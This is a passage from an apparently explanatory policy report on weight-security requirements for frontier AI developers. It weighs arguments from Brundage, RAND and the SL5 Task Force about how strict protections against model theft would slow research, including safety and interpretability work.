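Any DBT that includes leading states would require restrictions that researchers dislike. Brundage describes companies whose staff complain about using a company phone, let alone leaving their electronics outside the office. He argues that a company couldn't accept a measure that slowed its work by, say, 50 percent while its rivals were only months behind. Requiring security clearances for everyone would also exclude many of the foreign citizens that American AI companies depend on. RAND warned in 2025 that overly strict requirements could hold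 back innovation, create barriers for small firms and harm American competitiveness.

Safety research could suffer more than other work. Much of it consists of testing the most capable model available, retraining it in different ways and studying how it responds, so many researchers need access to the model that security staff most want to restrict. Under a rule that made models harder to steal, these researchers would wait longer for approval, share fewer results with other teams and have less help from the newest models. The company could then know less about whether its models were safe to use.

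The SL5 draft would burden research that needs direct access to the weights. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, would all take place inside the weight enclaves, which run only tested and signed code. A researcher who wanted to try five small variations of an experiment in an afternoon might spend that time waiting for permission. Thiergart and colleagues would keep other research in the wider isolated network, where the controls are looser, but this helps interpretability researchers least.

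Brundage replies that only the weights of a few models should be locked down, and that most researchers can use them without being able to copy them. He wants governments and charities to help pay for chips that protect models while they are running, and for open software that lets staff query and fine-tune a model securely. Some security tools also make work easier, as single sign-on did by giving people fewer passwords to remember. He also points out that billions of people rely every day on the cryptographic keys that protect internet commerce, although almost nobody has access to them.

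A DBT would put a developer at less of a competitive disadvantage if every leading developer had to meet the same one, since none would lose ground to a less careful domestic rival. This is a good argument for a common rule, and Google DeepMind likewise insists that the whole field adopt SL4. A common rule would still slow safety research, and at every company at once. That delay may be justified for a model whose theft could cause a catastrophe, but a regulator should take it into account when deciding which models to cover.

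The SL5 Task Force's plan would postpone the burden of full protection by having companies prepare early but switch to it only when they judged it necessary. This preserves researchers' freedom for as long as possible, but it works only if companies start preparing soon enough and recognise when to switch. In 2025, Thiergart said they were not on track to be able to switch at all.
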